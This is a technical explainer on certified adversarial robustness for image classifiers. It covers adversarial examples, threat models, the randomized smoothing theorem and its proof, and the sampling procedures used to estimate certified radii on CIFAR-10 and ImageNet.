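# Certified adversarial robustness: randomized smoothing and classifiers built on learned latent models

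## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input smaller than a stated size can alter a classifier's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still mislabel pictures that someone has deliberately altered in almost invisible ways.

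In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to pictures changed slightly so that a network mislabels them. They started from pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. For every picture they tried, they found a change that was barely visible. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

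In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, and moved every value by the same tiny step in that direction. The step was about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the result. The original shows a panda, and the altered copy looks the same, but GoogLeNet labels the copy a gibbon.

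Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. With many thousands of inputs, that shift can be large even though no pixel has moved by more than ε. Random noise does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel, so a classifier can do well on noisy pictures and still have no defence against an attacker. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation made it get all of them wrong.

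### The attacker, and the size of the change

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of which attacker the claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker here wants the classifier to give any wrong label. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and how its defence works. If the defence draws random noise, the attacker knows the noise distribution but not the draws. The attacker can add to the picture any perturbation δ whose ℓ2 norm is at most r. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture.

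With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels of an 8-bit image. The attacker could instead change ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

How much a perturbation of a given norm changes each pixel value depends on the size of the picture. Most results in this field come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels. A perturbation of norm 1.0, spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by between four and five levels, but each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture by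 only two-thirds of a level. An attack like the one on the panda, which changes every number by a full level, has a norm of about 1.5 on an ImageNet picture, so a certificate of radius 1.0 would not cover it.

Measuring attacks by the norm of the perturbation rests on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows, so its label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats. A slight rotation, for instance, can move a picture a long way in ℓ2 distance while a person sees the same object. They defend the practice on the grounds that the limit is precise enough to reason about, and that a classifier which fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, but it does not show that a classifier which withstands tiny perturbations will withstand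 realistic attackers, and robustness within an ℓ2 ball does not carry over to rotations.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

For years, researchers tested their defences against the attacks they knew of, and others then broke those defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. This made adversarial examples harder to find by the usual method but did not remove them.

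Some defences first cleaned the picture with a step that has no usable derivative, so an attacker could not compute the gradient directly. Athalye and colleagues got around this easily by running the step as designed but computing the gradient as though the step left the picture unchanged. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training, which trains the network on freshly made adversarial examples, held up best, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

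In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried attacks tailored to their own methods. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many other reported robustness figures fell once researchers adopted AutoAttack, a standard battery of complementary attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, the strongest ensemble of language-model agents broke 37% of its real-world defences without human help.

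Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, whereas showing that it works requires ruling out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. No amount of testing can do that, but a proof can rule out every attack within its threat model.

### Four kinds of accuracy

The certified radius of a picture is the distance within which a method proves that the classifier's prediction stays the same. It is specific to that picture and classifier, and it is usually smaller than the true distance to the nearest picture that the classifier labels differently. The table gives invented values for five test pictures, including values in the fourth column that would normally be unknown.

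| Picture | Classifier's answer | Certified radius | True distance to a different answer | Smallest successful perturbation an attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ship | ship | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Dog | dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Truck | truck | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frog | deer | 0.8 | 1.0 | no attack needed |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier gets four of the five right, so it is 80%.

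Empirical robust accuracy at radius r is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attack searches for adversarial perturbations of size at most r. At r = 0.5, the attack succeeds on the truck and fails on the cat, the ship and the dog, so the empirical robust accuracy is 60%. But the attack missed a perturbation of size 0.4 that makes the classifier get the dog wrong. A perfect attack would find it and lower the figure to 40%, the true robust accuracy.

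Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At a radius of 0.5, only the cat qualifies, so certified accuracy is 20%. At 0.25, the ship also qualifies, and certified accuracy rises to 40%. A certified accuracy can therefore be interpreted only if its radius is known.

Certified accuracy can never exceed the accuracy that the best attack leaves at the same radius. If a picture counts towards certified accuracy, the classifier labels it correctly and no perturbation within r changes the label, so every attack fails on it and it also counts towards robust accuracy. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes attacks as over-estimating robustness and certificates as under-estimating it. If the true robust accuracy is 40%, for example, an attack might leave 60% and a certificate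 might prove only 20%. Stronger attacks would lower the first estimate towards 40%, and better proofs would raise the second. The comparison holds only for the same classifier and the same norm. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports 49.4% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 8 levels, so that figure cannot be compared with a certified accuracy for an ℓ2 radius.

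The frog has a certified radius of 0.8, but its certified label is wrong. People often overlook that a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, and that checking whether it is correct requires a labelled test set. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the whole field. A deployed system receives pictures without labels, and an attacker may have altered a picture before it arrives, in which case the classifier can issue a valid certificate for the attacker's label. The paper's extreme example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which certifies everything and is useless. The paper concludes that certificates may at present provide more "security theater" than security, which goes further than the argument requires. A certificate still establishes that an attacker who starts from a correctly labelled picture and stays within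 the radius will fail, but it cannot establish whether a given picture started out clean.

### Soundness and completeness

An input is robust if no perturbation within the stated radius changes its prediction. A certification method is sound if it certifies only robust inputs, and complete if it certifies all of them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

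In the table, the method fails to certify the ship at radius 0.5 although the ship's true distance is 0.6, so the method is incomplete. If it had certified the dog at 0.5, it would have been unsound, which is far worse because the user would rely on a false guarantee. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify a picture, the picture may be vulnerable or the proof may be too weak.

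Some methods are sound only with high probability, because they rely on random samples and an unlucky draw can produce a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues limit that risk to 0.1% per image, so the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 test images is at most ten.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the certifier's code, even when the theorem behind it is sound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an attacker could exploit some earlier certifiers because their code was unsound in certain circumstances. Some relied on power iteration, a numerical approximation that does not guarantee soundness. Tobler, Syeda and Murray instead wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and verified the code itself.

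A single counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. Jung and Szyller looked for one by planting weak spots in a classifier. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, choosing pictures likely to lie near a boundary between classes, and trained a classifier that certifies its answers by adding noise. Then they attacked the pictures whose wrong labels the classifier had learned, trying to restore the original labels. The attack succeeded on 27% of them, but never within a positive certified radius. This is good evidence that the certificates were sound, but not proof, because the attack could have missed a counterexample.

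### One picture or the average picture

The same experiment shows that a classifier can have a high average certified radius while giving particular inputs almost no certified protection. The mean radius was 0.449 on regular pictures and 0.061 on the planted ones, and some pictures lost their certificates entirely.

A pointwise guarantee concerns one input, such as a picture for which no perturbation smaller than 0.9 changes the classifier's answer. A population guarantee concerns the average over inputs drawn from a distribution. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its robust risk is a population quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn input has some perturbation within the allowed size that leads to a wrong label. A robust risk of at most 10% doesn't determine whether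 a particular picture has such a perturbation.

If a classifier is built on a slightly wrong model of the data, the resulting loss in certified accuracy can be bounded. When the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is at most ε nats, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02, that is at most ten percentage points. The bound does not show which images account for the loss, so it cannot be used to correct the certificate for any individual image.

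Certified accuracy on a test set counts pointwise certificates, and it describes the wider population only so far as the test pictures are a fair sample. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a bound for random perturbations, and the same reasoning works for adversarial ones. If a method certifies s out of m independently drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the population share is at least s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)). Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. With ψ = 0.05 the formula subtracts about six points, which supports a population share of at least 43%. With 10,000 pictures it would subtract only 1.4 points.

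### Where certificates come from

The certificates in the following sections come from noise, margins or exhaustive verification. The noise method classifies many randomly disturbed copies of a picture and returns the most common answer, and a theorem converts the size of the majority into a certified radius. The margin method divides the difference between the top two class scores by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that difference can change as the input moves. If the margin is 0.6 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the answer is safe out to a distance of 0.3. Exhaustive verification computes the smallest margin anywhere within the allowed distance and checks that it is above zero. This method is exact and complete, but it requires so much computation that it is limited to fairly small networks.

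## The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The noise method involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is the ordinary network that labels the noisy copies of a picture x, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give them:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here ε is a random vector with one entry for each number in the picture. The entries are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is the same for every picture.

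The smoothed classifier's vote shares change gradually from one picture to a neighbouring one, even where the base classifier's answer can change abruptly. Moving x slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If class A had a large majority in the old cloud, it must still have a majority in the new one.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the cloud can move. Suppose the base classifier labels noisy copies of x as class A with probability at least pA, and as any other single class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at every point x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

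R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean zero and standard deviation one, falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which the variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Because the Gaussian is symmetric about zero, Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). With only two classes, or when nothing is known about how the remaining probability is split among the other classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

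With σ = 0.5, if 90% of noisy copies get the label A, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If 99% do, it is about 1.16. Knowing more about the runner-up can increase the radius slightly. For example, if A has 90% and no other class has more than 5%, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.73.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier or the data. The classifier can be a network of any size and design, it can be inaccurate, and it can even give random answers. The input x could be a photograph, a drawing or static. The theorem requires only the two probabilities, pA and pB. Nobody can compute these exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers use sampling to get a lower bound for pA and an upper bound for pB, and the theorem holds with those bounds. A network trained only on clean pictures usually does badly on noisy ones, which makes pA low, so researchers train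 the base classifier on noisy pictures.

### Why it is true

The proof is easiest with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if the base classifier returns A with probability greater than one half under noise centred there. We know only that the base classifier returns A with probability at least pA under noise centred at x. The proof therefore looks for the worst case, which is the base classifier that satisfies this bound but is least likely to return A under noise centred at x + δ.

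This worst classifier must give the label A to a region that contains at least pA of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second. For each point z, what counts is the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, that ratio is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases as z moves further in that direction. The worst classifier therefore assigns label A to the half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the other label to everything beyond it.

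No other region that contains the same share of the first cloud contains a smaller share of the second, the one around x + δ. Compared with the half-space, such a region leaves out some points inside the half-space and includes some outside it, and these two sets have equal weight in the first cloud. Every point it adds has a higher ratio than every point it leaves out, so the exchange can only raise its share of the second cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 uses this argument to identify the best statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

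The rest takes place on a line. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to contain exactly pA of the first cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. The second cloud's centre is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the half-space contains

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the second cloud. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius.

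With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the decision boundary is, in the worst case, 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of length 0.4, class A keeps at least 68% of the votes, whatever the base classifier is. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at length 0.64 and 38% at 0.8, where class A may lose.

With more than two classes, a second half-space gives the worst case for the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to A's guaranteed share and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

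### The radius as a margin

The theorem can also be proved with the margin method from the previous section, which divides the gap between two scores by the fastest rate at which it can close. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a short proof of this kind in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of x some particular label. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

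The half-space is the extreme case here too, because it makes p change fastest among all base classifiers with the same value of p at x. That rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Converting p into Φ⁻¹(p) divides the rate by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

In the running example, the two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so their scores on the new scale are 1.28 and −1.28 and the margin is 2.56. With σ = 0.5, each score can move by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the margin can shrink by at most 4 per unit. Dividing 2.56 by 4 again gives a radius of 0.64.

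Salman and colleagues also proved a simpler bound on how fast the probability itself can change, but that bound never certifies a radius above about 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Changing to the Φ⁻¹ scale works so well because it removes this limit.

### What "tight" means here

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these class probabilities alone. If pA + pB ≤ 1, then for every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has these probabilities at x, but its smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. The half-spaces from the proof provide such a classifier. So no set that extends beyond the ball can be certified from these probabilities alone.

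The theorem implies only that some classifier with the same two probabilities changes its answer just outside the certified radius. A given smoothed classifier may be far more robust.

Cohen and colleagues give an extreme case, in which each input is a single number and σ = 1. Suppose the base classifier returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. Adding noise to the input 0 gives a value in the middle interval 46% of the time, and adding noise to any other input does so less often. "Yes" therefore wins at every input, so no perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's answer. But at 0 the winning probability is only 54%, so the theorem certifies a radius of just 0.1. The certificate is sound but incomplete, in the terms of the previous section.

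For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate is exact. The classifier returns the sign of w·x + b, and its flat boundary lies at distance D = |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from x. Gaussian noise centred at x puts more than half its probability on x's side of the boundary, so smoothing doesn't change the classifier's answers. The noisy input stays on that side with probability Φ(D/σ), so the formula gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D.

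For a linear classifier, the certified radius does not depend on the noise level σ. At a distance of 0.64 from the boundary, the winning probability pA is 90% with σ = 0.5 and only 74% with σ = 1, but the certified radius is 0.64 in both cases. Increasing σ multiplies Φ⁻¹(pA) by a larger number but also lowers pA, and the two effects balance exactly.

### From differential privacy to ImageNet

Several researchers had proposed adding noise as a defence before anyone could prove that it worked. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), using an idea from the study of confidential databases. A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one record in a database barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels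 as the records. If a noisy network is private in this sense, a small change to the picture can't change its average scores by much, so the prediction stays the same if the top class has a large enough lead.

In the simplest version, a change within the allowed size can multiply or divide any class's average score by at most e^β, where β measures the strength of the privacy. The top class is safe if its score is more than e^(2β) times the runner-up's, because its score may fall by a factor of e^β while the runner-up's rises by the same factor.

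PixelDP, a system by Lecuyer and colleagues, produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet. One version certified 59% of test pictures against ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09, and another certified 40% up to 0.2. The certified radii were small partly because the privacy bound is loose. For σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound as Cohen and colleagues restate it gives a radius of about 0.28. The later theorem gives 1.16 for the same probabilities, about four times as large. Later in 2018, Bai Li, Changyou Chen and colleagues proved a stronger bound using information theory, though it was still loose.

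Cohen and colleagues closed the gap with a theorem in 2019. The table shows the ImageNet results they published with it, using the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper's summary lists σ = 0.50 for radius 2.0, but its detailed results show that the 19% came from σ = 1.00.)

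These numbers are now out of date. Within months, Salman and colleagues raised the first from 49% to 56% by training the base classifier differently, without changing the theorem. But in 2019, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The table also shows that certifying a large radius reduces accuracy. With σ = 1.00, the smoothed classifier can certify perturbations of length 3, but it gets fewer than half of the unaltered pictures right.

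### Does the radius keep up with the size of the picture?

The formula for R does not contain d, the number of values in a picture, but the length of the noise vector grows with d. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which for σ = 0.5 is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) contrasts this length with the certified radius, which is at best about 4σ. The proof above explains the difference. Only the noise along the direction of δ protects against δ, and the noise in any single direction has standard deviation σ, regardless of d.

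Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can withstand more noise. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on pictures of 56 by 56 pixels. A new classifier can handle pictures of 112 by 112 by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels and passing the result to the old base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the noise level and get exactly the same votes. Its certified radius is therefore twice as large.

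This argument is correct, but it doesn't improve the guarantee per pixel. The larger picture has four times as many pixels, so changing every pixel by a given amount produces a perturbation that is also twice as long.

### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks, including the one on the panda, limit the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. If each of d values changes by at most r, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d.

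For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, which is the two-thirds of an intensity level mentioned in the previous section.

The conversion does give useful results at very small radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 2/255 per value, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The best method without smoothing in their comparison reached 63.6%. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2% of images at 1/255.

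The conversion does much worse for changes of 8/255, which researchers test more often. Covering these changes on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, and the best classifiers of Salman and colleagues reached only 25% certified accuracy at 1.75. ImageNet requires a radius of 12.2. Even if 99% of the noisy copies got the same label, σ would have to be about 5.2, five times the range from black to white.

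### Would another kind of noise do better?

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. Three papers from February 2020, starting from different premises, gave largely negative answers for ℓ∞ and for every ℓp norm with p above 2. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, so the largest change counts for more as p grows.

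Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across the values of the picture, with a symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ. If the top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least one half, then no certificate that must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities can exceed an ℓp radius of

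σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For ℓ∞, the power of d is √d. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the values, which is roughly the overall brightness of the picture. The sum of d independent noise values has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because the values largely cancel. An attacker who raises every value by t shifts the sum by td, so a t of the order of σ/√d is enough to change the answer, whatever the shape of the noise.

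With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the bound is about 2.3/255, while Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255. So no other noise of this kind could certify a radius more than about three times as large at the same noise level. Noise spread uniformly over a cube does far worse, even though the cube has the same shape as the set of ℓ∞ attacks. Kumar and colleagues showed that the ℓ∞ radius it certifies shrinks in proportion to 1/d, and in the same example that radius could not exceed about 0.003/255.

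Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the requirement that the noise be independent across pixels. They assumed that one noise distribution must protect every possible base classifier at every input where the top class leads by more than a fixed gap. The distribution must then stay almost the same after any allowed shift, since otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. From this they derived a minimum noise variance for at least 99% of the pixels, which grows in proportion to d for a fixed ℓ∞ radius. Because pixel values have a fixed range, they concluded that the noise will obscure the content of large enough images.

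The third result is the most general. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allowed the noise distribution to vary from one input to another in any way at all. They made two demands of it:

- Robustness: if a class leads by a fixed amount at x, it must not lose its majority at any point within the certified radius, whatever the base classifier is.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, there must be some base classifier whose vote shares at the two inputs differ by at least a fixed amount.

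They proved that when the lead in the first requirement is small enough relative to the difference in the second, the ℓ∞ radius can be at most a constant divided by √d. Gaussian noise achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

The second demand, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is stronger than that for ℓ∞. Two pictures are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 even if they differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, and no sensible image classifier needs to tell them apart. In the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier gives up this ability. Each time the number of pixels quadruples, the variance of the noise also quadruples, which is the growth that Blum and colleagues require. Accuracy stays the same because the content of a photograph is spread over many pixels. So the theorems don't rule out a fixed ℓ∞ radius for ever larger versions of the same photographs.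 This helps little in practice, because the noise needed at today's image sizes is already far too strong.

For ℓ2, Gaussian noise gives a radius that does not shrink as d grows, so *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) goes too far when it says such results suggest that smoothing is "a doomed method for high-dimensional learning problems". Even for ℓ∞, the limits apply only to certificates based solely on the vote shares at x. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that gets larger radii by measuring more about the base classifier, though it is about 100 times slower.

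## Estimating the radius from a finite number of noisy samples

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) requires pA, the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the picture as class A. Computing pA exactly would require integrating the Gaussian density over the region that the network labels A. But nobody can describe that region for a deep network whose inputs have 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, so the only practical method is to draw noisy copies and count how many the classifier labels A.

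Counting noisy samples gives only an estimate of pA, and an overestimate makes the radius too large. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on pA that rarely exceeds the true value.

### CERTIFY

Their certification procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the picture and choose the class that the base classifier returns most often.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
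3. Convert the count into a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method from 1934. If the classifier assigns the chosen class to k of the n copies, the bound is the value of pA at which a count of k or more would have probability α. A count that high would be even less likely if the true pA were lower.

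With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound on pA is 89.7% and the certified radius is 0.63. Someone who knew that pA was exactly 90% could certify 0.64, so the uncertainty reduces the radius by only about 0.01. CERTIFY assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up instead of estimating it separately. This also reduces the radius very little, since most of the votes that A loses usually go to a single class, as Cohen and colleagues found.

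The two batches must be separate because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a class chosen before the count. If one batch served both purposes, CERTIFY would tend to choose a class whose count in that batch was high by chance. Suppose two classes each have almost exactly half the probability. Each has about a 0.1% chance of a count high enough to produce an unwarranted certificate, so using a single batch would roughly double the risk to 0.2%. A single batch is safe if the error allowance α is split among the bounds for all the classes.

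The first batch can be small because choosing the wrong class from it rarely leads to a false certificate. A class with less than half the probability will almost never get a lower bound above one half, so CERTIFY abstains.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even if all n votes agree, pA could still be slightly below 1. For a given pA, the probability of n votes for A in a row is pAⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote, α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

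σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The table compares unanimous votes with a 90% majority.

| Noisy copies counted | Ceiling | Ceiling for σ = 0.5 | Radius for σ = 0.5 if 90% of votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 0.63 |

If 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, using more than 10,000 copies barely increases the certified radius. If all of them get the same label, the radius keeps growing as copies are added, but very slowly. Certifying a radius of 4σ then takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

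The ceiling explains why, in published results, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows and then suddenly drops to zero. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of their ImageNet images at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0. The ceiling was 1.91, so even a perfectly robust classifier could not have been certified at 2.0.

### What α means

For a single image, α limits the probability that random noise causes CERTIFY to return a false certificate, not the probability that an attack succeeds. With α = 0.001, in at least 99.9% of runs CERTIFY either abstains or returns a radius within which no attack can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The limit applies to one run, so a user who runs CERTIFY many times and keeps the largest radius loses the guarantee.

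For a test set of 500 pictures, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the probability of at least one would be 39% if each picture independently carried the full 0.1% risk. To be 99.9% confident in all 500 certificates at once, one can divide α by 500, which lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

Cohen and colleagues also show how to correct a reported certified accuracy for possible false certificates. They certified 49% of 500 ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, and their formula gives a corrected accuracy of at least 48% with 99.9% confidence. This correction covers only errors caused by randomly sampling the noise. Generalising from the 500 pictures to the wider population requires a separate correction of about six points, given in the first section.

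### PREDICT, and how to make it abstain

A user who needs the smoothed classifier's prediction but not a radius can run PREDICT, which takes less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of the input, finds the two classes predicted most often, and abstains if the difference between their counts could plausibly be due to chance. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true prediction is at most α.

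With 100 copies split between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains unless the leading class gets at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture, got 65% right and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it got 69% right and abstained on 1%. The smoothed classifier gets most of the pictures on which PREDICT abstained with 100 copies wrong.

An attacker can exploit this need for a clear lead. Suppose σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, which gives a certified radius of 0.64. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.62 reduces A's share to just under 52%. The smoothed classifier still returns A, so the certificate holds. But the split is so close to even that PREDICT abstains more than 99% of the time with 100 noisy copies and about half the time with 10,000.

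Cohen and colleagues point out that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which A keeps a comfortable lead. The proof in the previous section shows that A keeps at least a share s of the votes out to a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(s)). In this example, A keeps at least 75% out to 0.30, and at that share PREDICT returns A about 97% of the time with only 100 copies. This smaller radius is more relevant for a system that must always give an answer.

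### The cost, and attempts to lower it

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would take 64 days. Newer hardware has not solved the problem, partly because networks have grown. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report 123.5 seconds per ImageNet picture in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, using a much faster card and a larger network.

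The simplest way to save time is to draw fewer noisy copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any n fixed in advance, so the guarantee still holds, and the only drawback is a smaller radius. Stopping as soon as the count looks good enough would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky count. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because their bounds remain valid however often one checks them. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method of this kind by Václav Voráček cut the time on ImageNet to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy and a guarantee as strong as the original.

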